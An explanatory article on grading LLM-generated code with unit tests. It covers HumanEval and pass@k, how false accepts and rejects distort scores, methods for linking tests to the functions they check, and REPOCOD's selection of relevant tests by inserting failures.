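# Unit tests as the grading signal for generated code: test selection, coverage and execution cost

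## How running tests turns a program into a grade

Code generation is the task of writing a working program from a description, and since about 2021 large language models have been the usual tool for it. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of programming problems. Most of these benchmarks use unit tests to check whether an answer is right. The grader runs the model's program (the candidate) on inputs chosen in advance and compares the results with those a correct program should give, so nobody has to read the code.

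A unit test consists of an input, a call to the code with that input, and an expected result. The Python documentation's *unittest* page has much the same definition: a test case checks for a specific response to particular inputs, and a test suite is a collection of test cases. A test can be as short as one line. Suppose that a function named `common` should return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. Then this is a test of it:

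```
assert common([5, 3, 2, 8], [3, 2]) == [2, 3]
```

The line calls the function on two lists and raises an error unless the answer is exactly `[2, 3]`.

`common` is problem 58 of HumanEval, one of the first benchmarks of this kind and for years among the most widely used. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced HumanEval together with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code. Each of the 164 problems gives the first line of a Python function and a docstring (the plain-English description at the top of the function), and the model must write the body. The OpenAI team wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, which already contained solutions to existing contest problems.

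In OpenAI's published dataset, each problem also comes with a reference solution, which is human-written code that the benchmark treats as correct, and a short function called `check` that holds the tests. The grader joins the model's text to the prompt and passes the finished function to `check`. *CodeEval* (2026), a teaching-oriented benchmark, still stores a problem description, a reference solution and a set of tests for each task, and adds labels for topic and difficulty.

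The test suites are small. Chen and colleagues report an average of 7.7 tests per problem. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 9.6 and a median of 7. Their average is higher partly because the tests for four problems compare the candidate with the reference solution on about a hundred random inputs. Without those four problems, the average is 7.3. Liu and colleagues also rewrote all the reference solutions and found 18 defects in the originals, ten of them logic errors.

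A candidate passes only if it passes every test. OpenAI's grading program, *human eval*, records each candidate as "passed", "failed" or "timed out", and only "passed" counts as a success. In 2021, APPS, a benchmark of contest problems, also reported the share of tests that a program passed. Chen and colleagues counted only programs that passed every test, but they explain that APPS included the partial measure because early models solved so few problems outright that the strict measure was noisy.

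Partial credit can be misleading because a program can easily pass some tests without solving the problem. A function that should answer yes or no can pass half of a balanced suite by always answering no. In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) collected more plausible wrong programs, which they call counterfeits. For HumanEval, a counterfeit is an incorrect program that passes at least 10% of an enlarged test suite. They found counterfeits from every model they sampled and at every level of difficulty, and a score based on the share of tests passed would have given all of them some credit.

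Under the strict rule, an extra test can only change a program's grade from pass to fail. Larger suites therefore catch more wrong programs, but they are also more likely to fail a correct program because of a bad test.

### Why graders run the program

Before HumanEval, researchers mostly scored generated code by its resemblance to a reference solution. The standard measure was BLEU, borrowed from machine translation, which counts the short sequences of words that two texts share. CodeBLEU, a later variant, also takes some account of code structure. Under both measures, a correct program can score poorly, because a problem can be solved in many ways and most correct programs look unlike the reference. A candidate for `common`, for example, might loop over the first list, intersect two sets, or sort both lists and walk through them in parallel.

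Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores for the HumanEval answers of their 12-billion-parameter Codex model and plotted correct and incorrect answers separately. On the four randomly chosen problems that they show, the two distributions overlap so much that no cut-off would separate them, and incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones. In *Can Language Models Replace Programmers for Coding?*, Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work in which both BLEU and CodeBLEU often disagreed with human judgements of code. They call execution imperfect but better because it checks behavior directly.

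Chen and colleagues also argue that programmers already judge code by whether it passes tests. Few organizations fully follow test-driven development, which requires writing all the tests before the program, but most want new code to pass tests before they merge it.

An alternative to testing is to prove that the program is right for every input. Liu and colleagues (2023) call this the ideal but set it aside as too hard to do for arbitrary problems. A proof also needs an exact statement of what the function should do, which a docstring seldom provides.

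An alternative to running tests is to have a model read the candidate program and judge whether it is correct. When Gu and colleagues tried this on an even mix of correct programs and plausible but incorrect ones, GPT-3.5 and two open models were right about 60% of the time and GPT-4 about 80%, where guessing would give 50%. Those models are long out of date, so little can be inferred from these figures about current ones. When asked to predict the output of an incorrect program, the weaker models frequently gave the output that a correct program would have produced, a mistake an interpreter cannot make.

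### From many samples to one score

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can yield a correct program on one attempt and a broken one on the next. The usual score is therefore pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts passes all tests.

The obvious way to measure it is to draw k candidates per problem and see whether any passes, but the result then depends heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n (200 in their experiments), count the number c that pass, and work out how often a random choice of k from those n would include at least one of the c:

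pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures, so one minus the fraction is the share with at least one pass. The benchmark's score is the average of that share over all problems.

If n = 10 candidates are tested and c = 3 pass, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, the share of candidates that passed. For k = 5, there are C(7, 5) = 21 ways to pick five failures and C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick any five candidates, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

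Chen and colleagues show that skipping the combinatorics and taking 0.30 as the chance of success on each attempt gives a biased estimate. Here that shortcut gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83, and comparing this with the combinatorial result shows the size of the gap.

The score depends heavily on k. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k amounts to letting someone who knows the tests pick the best of k answers. A user who wants one working function has no one to make that choice, so pass@1 is closer to what that user would experience.

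In all of this, c is the number of candidates that passed the tests, which need not be the number that are correct.

### A wrong answer to problem 58

ChatGPT's answer to problem 58, which Liu and colleagues reproduce on their conference poster, shows how the two numbers come apart. With its variable renamed, the body of the function is:

```
shared = list(set(l1).intersection(set(l2)))
shared.sort()
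return list(set(shared))
```

The first line finds the common elements and removes repeats, and the second sorts them. The third turns the sorted list into a set and back into a list, presumably to remove repeats, though the first line has already done so. A Python set does not keep its elements in order, so this can undo the sorting.

Two of HumanEval's tests show why the error went unnoticed. One calls the candidate function on `[4, 3, 2, 8]` and an empty list, so the right answer is an empty list, which cannot be out of order. The other, quoted earlier, uses `[5, 3, 2, 8]` and `[3, 2]`, and the candidate correctly returns `[2, 3]`. It also passed the rest of the suite, so HumanEval counted it as correct.

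The function now receives `[6, 8, 1]` twice. The second line produces `[1, 6, 8]`, which is right, and the third returns `[8, 1, 6]`.

This happens because the standard Python interpreter stores a small set in eight slots and puts each small whole number in the slot given by its remainder after division by eight. So 8 goes to slot 0, 1 to slot 1 and 6 to slot 6, and Python reads them back in slot order. The numbers 2 and 3 come out sorted only because they go to slots 2 and 3. Any handful of different numbers from 0 to 7 will also come out sorted, so a person who writes tests with small, convenient numbers can easily miss this error.

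The mistake is not rare. When Liu and colleagues graded many models' answers with the extra inputs they had generated, the pass rate on this problem fell by 28.5%. The example also shows why text similarity is a poor grading signal. Changing the last line to `return shared` would make the program correct but barely change its BLEU score.

### What grading errors do to a score

ChatGPT's `common` is a false accept, a wrong candidate that passes every test in its grading suite. The opposite error is a false reject, a correct candidate that fails at least one test.

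False rejects often come from ambiguous problem descriptions. If a docstring doesn't say what the function should return for an empty list, two sensible programmers may choose differently, and the test will accept only one of the two solutions. When Chen and colleagues gathered extra training problems from contest sites and public projects, they noted that tests could penalize valid solutions in this way. They had Codex attempt each problem 100 times and dropped the problem if no attempt passed. This filter removes very hard problems as well as unfair ones.

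The machine that runs the tests can also cause wrong grades. OpenAI warns users of its grading program that correct code may fail if the machine runs short of memory.

How much do the two errors matter to a benchmark score? Let p be the true share of candidates that are correct, a the share of wrong candidates that the tests accept, and b the share of correct candidates that the tests reject. The observed pass rate is then

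observed rate = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

The first term counts correct programs that pass the tests, and the second counts wrong programs that pass. For illustration, suppose a = 0.1 and b = 0.2.

| True share correct (p) | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Observed rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.17 | +0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.73 | −0.17 |

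When a model is weak, most of its candidates are wrong, so there are many chances for false accepts and the score comes out too high. At p = 0.5 the two errors partly cancel, and the observed score of 0.45 is close to the true value. At p = 0.9 false accepts add one percentage point while false rejects remove eighteen. Even a model that never made a mistake would score only 0.80. The errors cancel exactly at p = a/(a + b), which is one third here. Above that, the score is too low, and the gap widens as the model improves.

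The top row of that table no longer applies to benchmarks of short, self-contained functions. Liang and colleagues reported that existing models already scored above 90% pass@1 on such benchmarks. In that range, a faulty test is likely to reduce accuracy more than a missing one.

The errors also shrink the measured differences between models. The formula multiplies every true difference by 1 − a − b, so with these values of a and b, a gap of ten points is measured as seven.

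It would be convenient to measure a and b once and correct every score accordingly, but the two rates need not be the same for every model. Some models make crude mistakes that any test will catch, and others make mistakes like the one in problem 58. When Liu and colleagues added tests to HumanEval, two open models that had not beaten ChatGPT on the original suite moved ahead of it, which could not have happened if the old tests had been equally lenient to all three. The value of k matters as well. If each wrong candidate had an independent 2% chance of slipping through, a problem that a model never truly solves would still count as solved at k = 100 about 87% of the time. (Real mistakes tend to repeat from one sample to the next, so the true figure would usually be lower.)

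A benchmark's builders influence both error rates when they choose which tests to run. The choice is trivial for HumanEval, because each function comes with a handful of tests written for it. It is much harder when the function comes from a real software project. REPOCOD, a benchmark by Liang and colleagues, takes 980 functions from 11 large Python projects. For an average task, the project has 17,974 tests, most of them unrelated to the function.

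The builders must also decide how much the tests should check. Counting the lines that the tests run is not enough to decide this, because a test can run every line of `common` and still miss the lost ordering, as the original suite did.

Running the tests also takes time. OpenAI's example run graded 32,800 HumanEval candidates, 200 for each problem, in about 16 minutes. Running every available test for REPOCOD's 980 tasks took 216.9 hours.

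## Working out which function a test is for

To grade generated code for a function in a real software project, a benchmark's builders must work out which of the project's tests are for that function. This is not always obvious, because one test often calls several functions.

The usual starting point is the test's focal function, meaning the function whose behavior the test's author set out to check. The term comes from Ghafari, Ghezzi and Rubinov (2015), in *Automatically identifying focal methods under test in unit test cases*, at a time when most research linked tests only to whole classes. (A class bundles some data with functions that work on it. Programmers call those functions methods, so much of the literature says "focal method".)

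The code below defines a small bank account class and one test.

```
class Account:
    def __init__(self):
        self.total = 0
        self.history = []

    def deposit(self, amount):
        self.total += amount
        self.record("in", amount)

    def withdraw(self, amount):
        self.total -= amount
        self.record("out", amount)

    def record(self, kind, amount):
        self.history.append((kind, amount))

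    def get_balance(self):
        return self.total

def test_withdraw():
    account = Account()
    account.deposit(10)
    account.withdraw(6)
    assert account.get_balance() == 4
```

The focal function of this test is `withdraw`. The first line runs the constructor, `__init__`, which sets up a new account. The test then pays in 10 so that there is money to take out, withdraws 6 and checks that 4 is left.

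A test can relate to a function in three ways that are easy to confuse. It names the function if the function's name appears in the test's name. It reaches the function if running the test executes the function, directly or through other functions. It checks the function's result if a wrong result would make an assertion fail.

| Function | Named | Reached | Result checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| `withdraw` | yes | yes | the balance, but not the history |
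| `deposit` | no | yes | the balance, but not the history |
| `__init__` | no | yes | the starting balance, but not the history |
| `get_balance` | no | yes | yes |
| `record` | no | yes | no |

This test would still pass if `record` did nothing, because no assertion checks the history. The author used `deposit` only for setup, but the test would fail if `deposit` added 9 instead of 10, because the final balance would be 3.

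The focal function depends on what the test's author meant to check, and none of these relations determines that. If the author had named the test `test_get_balance`, its focal function would presumably be `get_balance`, even though the test would run exactly the same code. If the name were `test_issue_212`, the focal function would probably still be `withdraw`, but the name would no longer help identify it.

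Vercammen, Demeyer and Van Roy, in *Focal Methods for C/C++ via LLVM*, discuss a very similar test and propose looking for the last call that changed the value in the assertion. Here that is `withdraw`, since `get_balance` only reads the total. They tried their tool on a C++ project with 222 tests, from which they picked 61 because each was meant to check one function. The tool found the right function for 47 of the 61. Eight of the failures were tests that only confirm that the code raises no error, so there was no value to trace.

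Many tests check more than one function. In *TCTracer*, White and Krinke (2022) assembled 218 hand-judged links between tests and functions in four open-source Java projects. The median test checked one function, but the mean was 1.66, and one test in Gson, a data-conversion library, checked twelve.

### Matching names

Names are the easiest evidence to check, because a program can compare them without running any code. *Methods2Test* (Tufano, Deng and colleagues, 2022) used names to link tests to focal methods across 91,385 open-source Java projects.

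The matching program first finds the class a test is for, then the method. Java projects usually keep their tests in a folder tree that mirrors the main code, so the tests for `src/main/java/Account.java` should be in `src/test/java/AccountTest.java`. The program follows the mirrored path and removes "Test" from the file's name to find the class. It then looks in that class for a method whose name matches the test's, so `testWithdraw` leads to `withdraw`. If no name matches, the program lists the methods of that class that the test calls. If there is exactly one, the program selects it as the focal method, which is the method being tested.

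Tufano and colleagues discard every test that neither rule can match to a method. A Java version of the account test would be discarded if it were named `testBalanceAfterPayment`, since it calls several of the class's methods. After removing duplicates, they had 780,944 pairs of a test and its focal method. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 97 pairs and judged 88 correct, or about 91%.

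That 91% is precision, the share of reported links that are right. It does not measure recall, the share of true links that a method finds. White and Krinke measured both, and found that linking a test to a function only when the two names matched exactly, apart from the word "test", gave 100% precision and 11% recall.

Exact matching does much better for whole classes, where White and Krinke measured a recall of 76% at the same precision. Developers tend to write one test class per class, but several tests per function. In Commons Collections, another Java library, `testDisjunctionAsUnionMinusIntersection` and `testDisjunctionAsSymmetricDifference` both check the function `disjunction`, and exact matching misses both. White and Krinke also cite a survey of five popular Android projects in which only 49% of test names contained the full name of the tested method.

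### Following the calls

A program can also find which functions a test calls through static analysis, which means reading the source code without running it. It builds a call graph, in which each function is a point and each call is an arrow, and follows the arrows from the test. In the account example, one arrow goes from `test_withdraw` to `withdraw` and another from `withdraw` to `record`, so the graph links the test to both functions.

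*CoderEval* (2023), a benchmark of functions from open-source projects, selects every test from which the graph has a path to the function. The graph does not show whether those tests try the function's different cases, so the benchmark's builders also measured branch coverage, the share of outcomes of the function's conditions that the tests execute. Where coverage was below 100%, the first author wrote more tests by hand.

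Static call graphs miss some links between tests and functions and add false ones. They miss calls that the program chooses while it runs, which *Learning Test Traces* (2019) tries to offset by also comparing names. For example, if a test reads the word "withdraw" from a settings file and calls whichever method has that name, nothing in the test's code points to `withdraw`. False links arise when several classes have a method of the same name. If savings accounts and current accounts each had their own `withdraw`, the analysis might not be able to determine which kind of account a test creates and would have to link the test to both. White and Krinke left static call graphs out of their tool because these false links made precision very low.

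Recording the calls while the test runs avoids both problems. A tracing program logs each function as it starts, so the log includes every method that actually ran, including those called indirectly. For REPOCOD, Liang and colleagues combine tracing with static analysis.

Tracing requires installing each project and running its tests, which White and Krinke consider too slow for a collection of a thousand projects. A trace also covers only one run, so it will miss a function that the test calls only on another operating system or after a particular random draw.

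Even a perfect trace shows only which functions a test ran. To find the focal function, researchers have to filter out setup and helper functions. One old rule picks the last function to return before an assertion. In the account test, this rule wrongly picks `get_balance`, a kind of error that White and Krinke describe as common. They also tried a score that favors functions few other tests run, reasoning that helpers run in many tests. A function scores 1 for a test if no other test runs it, and one half if every test does.

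These are their average results over the four projects:

| Rule for linking a test to a function it ran | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Names match exactly | 100% | 11% |
| Test's name contains the function's name | 91% | 35% |
| Last function to return before an assertion | 63% | 62% |
| Function that few other tests run | 59% | 75% |
| Average of all their scores | 79% | 83% |

All these rules considered only functions that the test had run. When White and Krinke applied the "contains" rule to source code alone, its precision fell from 91% to 37%, even though they also required the class names to match. Much of the precision of name matching therefore came from using the trace to limit which functions were considered.

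The figures may overstate the accuracy of the name-based rules, because the people who judged the true links could see the names. *Using Evolutionary Coupling to Establish Relevance Links Between Tests and Code Units* (2022) raises this concern about hand-made links, and notes that five of the eight techniques in an earlier version of TCTracer compare names. Accuracy also varies by project. White and Krinke ran their combined method on two further Java libraries, checked 25 links in each, and found that 22 were right in Commons Text but only five in Commons Net. Commons Net has many classes with nearly identical names, as well as empty tests, whose names can match a function even though they run no code.

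Later tools have added new kinds of evidence, but they haven't settled the problem. TestLinker has a language model guess the focal function's name from the test's code, then uses rules to find the function with that name. *Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (2025), a review that covers TestLinker, still calls the area under-explored. In *TestMap* (2026), Leary, Hanuska and Brown keep the links from static analysis of C# projects alongside records of which lines the tests ran and which deliberately inserted errors the tests caught.

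### Functions without usable tests

All these methods need an existing test, and most functions in real projects may have none that a benchmark can use. For *DevEval*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) took 500 popular Python projects, chosen partly because they had unit tests. After removing trivial functions, they had 590,365 candidates. They then looked for tests that called each function and kept 3,764 functions, or 0.6%.

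Le Hai, Nguyen and Bui (2024), in *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation*, report this as a loss of over 99% "due to the absence of suitable tests", and generate tests for their own benchmark instead. "Suitable" covers several requirements. Li and colleagues installed each project automatically, dropped functions whose tests would not run, and required the tests to pass on the reference solution and fail on wrong programs. Some of the discarded functions therefore had tests, but the project would not install or the assertions were too weak to be useful.

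This filter affects what the benchmark measures, because every task comes from the small minority of functions with working tests, and developers probably don't choose at random which functions to test. Li and colleagues did take care to match real projects in other respects. For example, 73% of their final 1,874 tasks depend on other code in the project, the same share as in the 500 projects they started from. Liang and colleagues calculated from the published data that the tasks have an average of 2.1 tests each, so even the surviving functions are not heavily tested.

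### Writing tests for a chosen function

Benchmark builders can avoid the matching problem by choosing a function first and then writing tests for it. In *R2E*, Jain, Shetty and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo write tests for Python functions from GitHub.

The model writes the inputs but not the expected results. The benchmark keeps the original function under a second name, runs it next to the candidate and compares the two outputs. For the `common` function from HumanEval, such an equivalence test could look like this:

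```
assert common([6, 8, 1], [6, 8, 1]) == ref_common([6, 8, 1], [6, 8, 1])
```

The model has to prepare whatever the function needs, but it does not have to work out that the answer is `[1, 6, 8]`. For a function that indexes a folder of radio signals, for example, it wrote a test that first creates a temporary folder of suitable files.

To check the tests themselves, Jain and colleagues also ran them with the original function in the candidate's place. Both copies should give the same outputs, so any failure meant the tests were faulty. About 44% of the generated test sets passed. For functions that depended only on code in their own file, 52% passed, compared with 35% when the model had to predict the outputs too.

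Of the failures, 40% came from using the wrong values or types and 21% from problems with the environment, such as missing files. In another 25%, the assertion failed even though the same function had produced both outputs. This can happen, for example, when a class doesn't define how to compare its objects, because Python then treats two separately created objects as unequal even if their contents are the same. The test must then compare the contents piece by piece.

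Passing this check does not make a set of tests strict. A test that compared only the lengths of two lists would pass when the function ran against itself, but it would also accept ChatGPT's unsorted answer to problem 58. Jain and colleagues also measured branch coverage, which averaged about 83%, but a test with a weak comparison can still have high coverage. The finished benchmark has 246 tasks from 137 projects, with an average of 11.5 tests each.

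Equivalence tests can also be too strict, since they treat everything the original function does as correct. If the original has a bug, a candidate without the bug will fail. If the original returns items in an order that the description doesn't specify, a candidate that uses another sensible order may also fail. Jain and colleagues had a model rewrite the descriptions with more detail, which should reduce these false rejections.

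The code that calls a function also indicates what the function must do. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation*, use this code in CallerEval, a benchmark of 263 Python functions that each have at least one real caller. They reuse a project's own tests where they can, finding them with a static call graph. For the other functions, they write tests based on the call sites, the places in the project where other code calls the function.

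One of their examples is `fetch_user_config`, which loads a user's settings. The code that draws the home page reads the result's `language` entry and looks for `mock_mode` in its list of features. The function must therefore return something with named entries, including features in a form the caller can search. The function's name and parameters don't show any of this.

For each call site c, let R(c) be the set of such requirements. Liu, Liang and colleagues group call sites that use the function in similar ways into usage patterns, collect the requirements of each pattern, and combine them into what they call a behavior sketch, B(f). Since every call site belongs to a pattern, the sketch contains every requirement from any of the n call sites:

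B(f) = R(c₁) ∪ R(c₂) ∪ … ∪ R(cₙ)

The researchers then write at most five test scenarios per function. Together, the scenarios must exercise every usage pattern and check every requirement in the sketch. The researchers must also justify each assertion from the calling code or the function's documentation. Three people build the tests independently and compare the results.

This last rule should prevent some of the false rejects that equivalence tests cause, because the tests check an accidental detail of the original function only if a caller or the documentation relies on it. But intended behavior that appears in neither place will go untested. The functions have 4.22 callers on average, but a function's callers may all use it in the same easy way. The method also takes far more human work than R2E's, which partly explains why CallerEval is small.

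### What a dataset needs and what a grader needs

Much of the work on focal functions is meant for training models that write tests rather than for grading code. In *Unit Test Case Generation with Transformers and Focal Context*, Tufano, Drain and colleagues (2020) trained such a model, AthenaTest, on the pairs in Methods2Test. The model receives a focal method and learns to produce the test that a developer wrote for it.

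For this purpose, pairing each test with one focal function is a sensible simplification. If the dataset instead paired `test_withdraw` with every function it reaches, the same test would be the right answer for five different functions, and the model would learn that a good test of `record` withdraws money and ignores the history. The model still needs information about the constructor and the helpers to write a working test, so Tufano, Drain and colleagues add the signatures of those functions (names, parameters and types) to the input.

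Such a dataset can also miss some links without much harm, whereas a wrong pair teaches the model something false. Methods2Test is large even though its rules discard every test they cannot match to a function. A very strict rule may still leave too few examples, so *ReAssert* (2020), another test-writing model, favoured recall for its training data and precision for the data used to tune and evaluate it.

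For a grader, missing a link is more serious than adding a wrong one, because it removes a test that might have caught a wrong candidate, while an unnecessary test mostly adds running time. With an average of 1.66 focal functions per test, a rule that allows only one per test can find at most 1/1.66 of the links, or about 60%, even if it never picks a wrong function. These links include only the functions each test is intended to check, so they leave out cases such as `test_withdraw` exposing a faulty `deposit` by accident.

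Vercammen and colleagues argue that focal tests are enough for mutation testing, a closely related task. Here a program makes many copies of some code, each with one small deliberate error, and checks whether any test fails. They reason that if every function has its own tests, those tests should catch any error in it, so the rest of the suite need not run. They had earlier estimated that this would make mutation testing at least 530 times faster on Apache Ant, a tool for building Java programs.

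The argument depends on developers writing a thorough test for each function and checking only one function per test. White and Krinke left Ant out of their function-level evaluation because many of its tests run whole build tasks, with no clear link to a single function. Vercammen and colleagues suggest going back to the full suite wherever a test breaks this assumption. Skipping a useful test matters more in grading, where it may let a wrong program pass, than in mutation testing, where it slightly distorts the estimate of how good the tests are.

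Ideally, a grader would use every test that checks the function's result. Those tests are hard to pick out in advance, but they all have to run the function, so selecting every test that runs it will include them. In the account example, if a model had to write `record`, a grader that selected tests by name would find none, while one that selected every test that runs `record` would find `test_withdraw`. That test would reject a version that crashes but accept one that does nothing. If the project also had a test that printed a statement from the account's history, the second grader would include it whatever its name, and the version that does nothing would fail.

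## Running only the tests that reach the function

Running a large project's tests for every candidate takes a long time. One early benchmark avoided the problem by using small projects. *RepoCoder* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced RepoEval, which asks models to complete single lines, calls to a project's own functions, and whole function bodies. RepoEval grades lines and calls by comparing them with the original code. This doesn't require running anything, so it could use eight repositories with 157 to 443 Python files each. It grades function bodies by running the repositories' own unit tests. Because this can be slow and expensive, it uses six smaller repositories for that task, chosen because they were easy to install, with 14 to 66 Python files each.

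Those six repositories provided 373 functions of 3 to 30 lines, 146 of them from one repository. Grading still took little compute, but the benchmark could not measure how well models write functions for large projects, where a function may depend on code in any of several hundred files.

Liang and colleagues kept the large projects in REPOCOD but cut the number of tests. For each task, the grader runs only the tests that depend on the function the model has to write. The 11 projects are mostly written in Python and have at least 2,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity. They include SymPy, which does symbolic mathematics, and scikit-learn, a machine-learning library that supplies 314 of the 980 tasks.

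### Breaking the function on purpose

To find the relevant tests, Liang and colleagues start with the discovery rules of pytest, a program for running Python tests. By default, pytest looks in files whose names start with `test_` or end with `_test` and collects the functions whose names start with `test`.

Next, Liang and colleagues find the functions that each test calls, using the tree-sitter parser for static analysis and Python's trace module for tracing. They keep the functions with more than ten lines of documentation and at least two lines of code as the benchmark's tasks.

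The resulting map from functions to tests can still miss some links. Suppose that the bank account class from the earlier example is part of a program, `bank.py`, that people can run from the command line. This test starts the program as a separate process:

```
def test_command_line():
    result = subprocess.run(
        ["python", "bank.py", "deposit", "10", "withdraw", "6"],
        capture_output=True, text=True)
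    assert result.stdout == "4\n"
```

The parser finds a call to `subprocess.run`, but it can't identify the text `"withdraw"` as a reference to a function. The trace module also misses the call to that function, because it follows only the Python process it runs in, and the function runs in another one.

Liang and colleagues therefore add a step that finds relevant tests by running them instead of following calls. They run every test in the project once and save the results. Then they replace one function with an assertion that always fails and run every test again. A test that passed before and fails now is relevant to that function. They repeat this for each function in the benchmark.

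This works across processes because the change is in the source file on disk. When the test starts its second process, Python loads the altered file, `withdraw` raises an error, and the program stops before it prints the balance. The test fails because it expects `4` and gets no output.

Celik, Vasic and colleagues (2017) handle separate processes differently. Their tool, RTSLinux, hooks into the operating system and monitors the requests programs make to start processes and use files, so it can detect what a test depends on, whichever of the test's processes is responsible. But a record of file use cannot distinguish between two functions in the same file, while failure insertion checks each function separately.

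### Fewer tests, but slower ones

Keeping only the relevant tests cut the average number per task from 17,974 to about 313, and the total running time from 216.9 hours to 22.6. Liang and colleagues do not state how many candidates, models or machines the hours cover. If they cover one candidate for each of the 980 tasks, run one after another, the figures work out as follows:

| | Every test | Relevant tests only | Relevant as a share of all |
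|---|---|---|---|
| Tests per task | 17,974 | 313 | 1.7% |
| Total time | 216.9 hours | 22.6 hours | 10.4% |
| Time per task | 797 seconds | 83 seconds | 10.4% |
| Time per test | 0.04 seconds | 0.27 seconds | – |

The percentages do not depend on that assumption, as long as both totals cover the same work. The relevant tests make up 1.7% of the tests but take 10.4% of the time, so a relevant test takes, on average, about six times as long as a test in the full run.

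The figures do not show why, but slow tests may be more likely to reach a given function. A test that runs a lot of code tends to take longer and reach more functions. In scikit-learn, for example, a test that trains a whole model will reach many more functions than one that checks the wording of an error message.

Start-up time may also contribute. However few tests it runs, the grader first has to start Python, load the project and collect the tests. On the same assumption about the hours, the 17,661 skipped tests account for 714 seconds per task, or 0.04 seconds each. If the 313 relevant tests were equally fast, they would take about 13 of the 83 seconds, leaving 70 for start-up. That is a lot for start-up alone, so both explanations may be partly right. If start-up does take up much of the time, dropping even more tests would save little.

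### Why the skipped tests should not matter

A candidate has to pass every test, so skipping a test is harmless only if the candidate was certain to pass it. Let T be the set of tests that pass with the reference solution, and let R be the tests in T that reach the function. Running R gives the same grade as running T if these three conditions hold:

- A test's result depends only on the code it executes.
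- The candidate differs from the reference solution only in the body of the function.
- R contains every test in T that reaches that body.

A test outside R never executes the function's body, the only code that changed, so it runs the same code as it did with the reference solution and passes again.

The builders compute R, the set of tests that call the reference solution, before they have seen any candidates, and they can use it for every candidate from every model. A test executes the same statements in the same order until it enters the function, whether it runs with the reference solution or a candidate, because nothing before that point differs. So a test that never calls the reference solution never calls a candidate either.

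Once the function starts, the two runs can differ in any way, but by then the test is already in R. The candidate may return a wrong value that sends the program down a different path, or it may never finish.

This reasoning is older than language models. When developers change a program, they can save time by rerunning only the tests that the change could affect, a practice called regression test selection. In *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (1997), Rothermel and Harrold define a selection method as safe if it picks every existing test that can reveal a fault in the changed program. They assume, as REPOCOD's method does, that the tests passed on the old version.

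Rothermel and Harrold's method first records which parts of the old program each test runs. It then steps through the old and new versions together, following each path until the code differs. It reruns the tests that reached that point in the old version. They prove that this is safe as long as the new version runs under the same conditions as the old one, a requirement they call controlled regression testing.

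Rothermel and Harrold's method can skip more tests than failure insertion can. In one of their examples, a function that averages the numbers in a file has three tests: an empty file, a file containing −1, which should produce an error, and a file containing 1, 2 and 3. All three tests reach the function, so failure insertion would normally keep them all. If a developer changes only the code that handles the error, Rothermel and Harrold's method selects just the test with −1.

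This extra precision would rarely help a benchmark. A model writes the whole body without seeing the original, so its code will usually differ from the original at the first line or soon after. Rothermel and Harrold describe a similar case where a developer adds a new check at the top of the averaging function. Their method then selects all three tests. A benchmark would also have to select tests separately for each candidate, instead of using one list for all of them.

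### Where the argument can fail

Failure insertion finds a test only if the inserted failure makes that test fail. Suppose that `withdraw` should raise an error when the account holds too little money, and that this test checks it:

```
def test_cannot_overdraw():
    account = Account()
    with pytest.raises(Exception):
        account.withdraw(6)
```

The test passes if the last line raises any ordinary error. A failed assertion raises one, so the test still passes after the insertion, and the grader leaves the test out. If no other test covers overdrafts, the grader will accept a candidate that lets customers overdraw. If the developer had written `pytest.raises(ValueError)`, the test would have failed after the insertion, because a failed assertion doesn't raise a `ValueError`.

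The same can happen if code between the test and the function catches all errors and continues with a default value. In both cases the trace module would normally record the call. Keeping every test that either tracing or failure insertion finds would therefore recover most of the missed tests, but it would also mean running some extra ones.

Inserting a failure into a function can select too many tests if the function runs when Python loads a file. If `bank.py` contains the line `RATES = load_rates()` outside any function, a failure inserted in `load_rates` stops the file from loading. Every test that imports the file then fails and looks relevant, even if it never uses an interest rate. Running the extra tests wastes time but does not make the grade wrong. Tracing could miss these calls, because pytest normally loads the test files and the code they import before it runs the first test.

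Failure insertion also keeps tests that reach a function but don't check what it does. For example, it marks the earlier `test_withdraw` as relevant to `record`, because the test fails if `record` crashes.

Some tests pass even though they contain assertions that never run. *RTj* (2019) presents a tool that searches Java projects for these "rotten green tests", and it found 427. In one, the assertion is inside a loop over a list that is always empty. If a test like this calls the function before the loop, a failure inserted into the function makes the test fail, so it counts as relevant. This is not a reason to run the irrelevant tests, but it means that a task with 313 relevant tests may have far fewer that check the function's results.

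A test's result can also depend on files, settings or stored data, which tests in the same suite often share. For example, one test might create an account file and a later test might withdraw money from that account. If the grader runs only the later test because it is the only one that reaches `withdraw`, the file is missing and a correct candidate fails. Benchmark builders can detect this by running the selected tests on the reference solution, which should pass them all.

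Failure insertion can reveal some of these dependencies. Suppose an early test calls a function that saves a result for later tests to use. When an assertion replaces that function, the later tests will fail, so they count as relevant even though they never call the function.

Some tests read code without running it, such as a test that checks the formatting of a project's source files. A badly formatted candidate would fail that test, but a neatly formatted assertion would pass, so the grader would skip the test. This matters little if the benchmark is supposed to measure only what the code does.

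The grader must enforce the condition that candidates differ only in the function's body. A model may return imports, helper functions or example calls along with the requested function, and these could affect tests that never call the function. Liang and colleagues prevent this by keeping only the first complete function in the model's output. However, a correct answer may fail if it relies on a helper function that the grader has removed.

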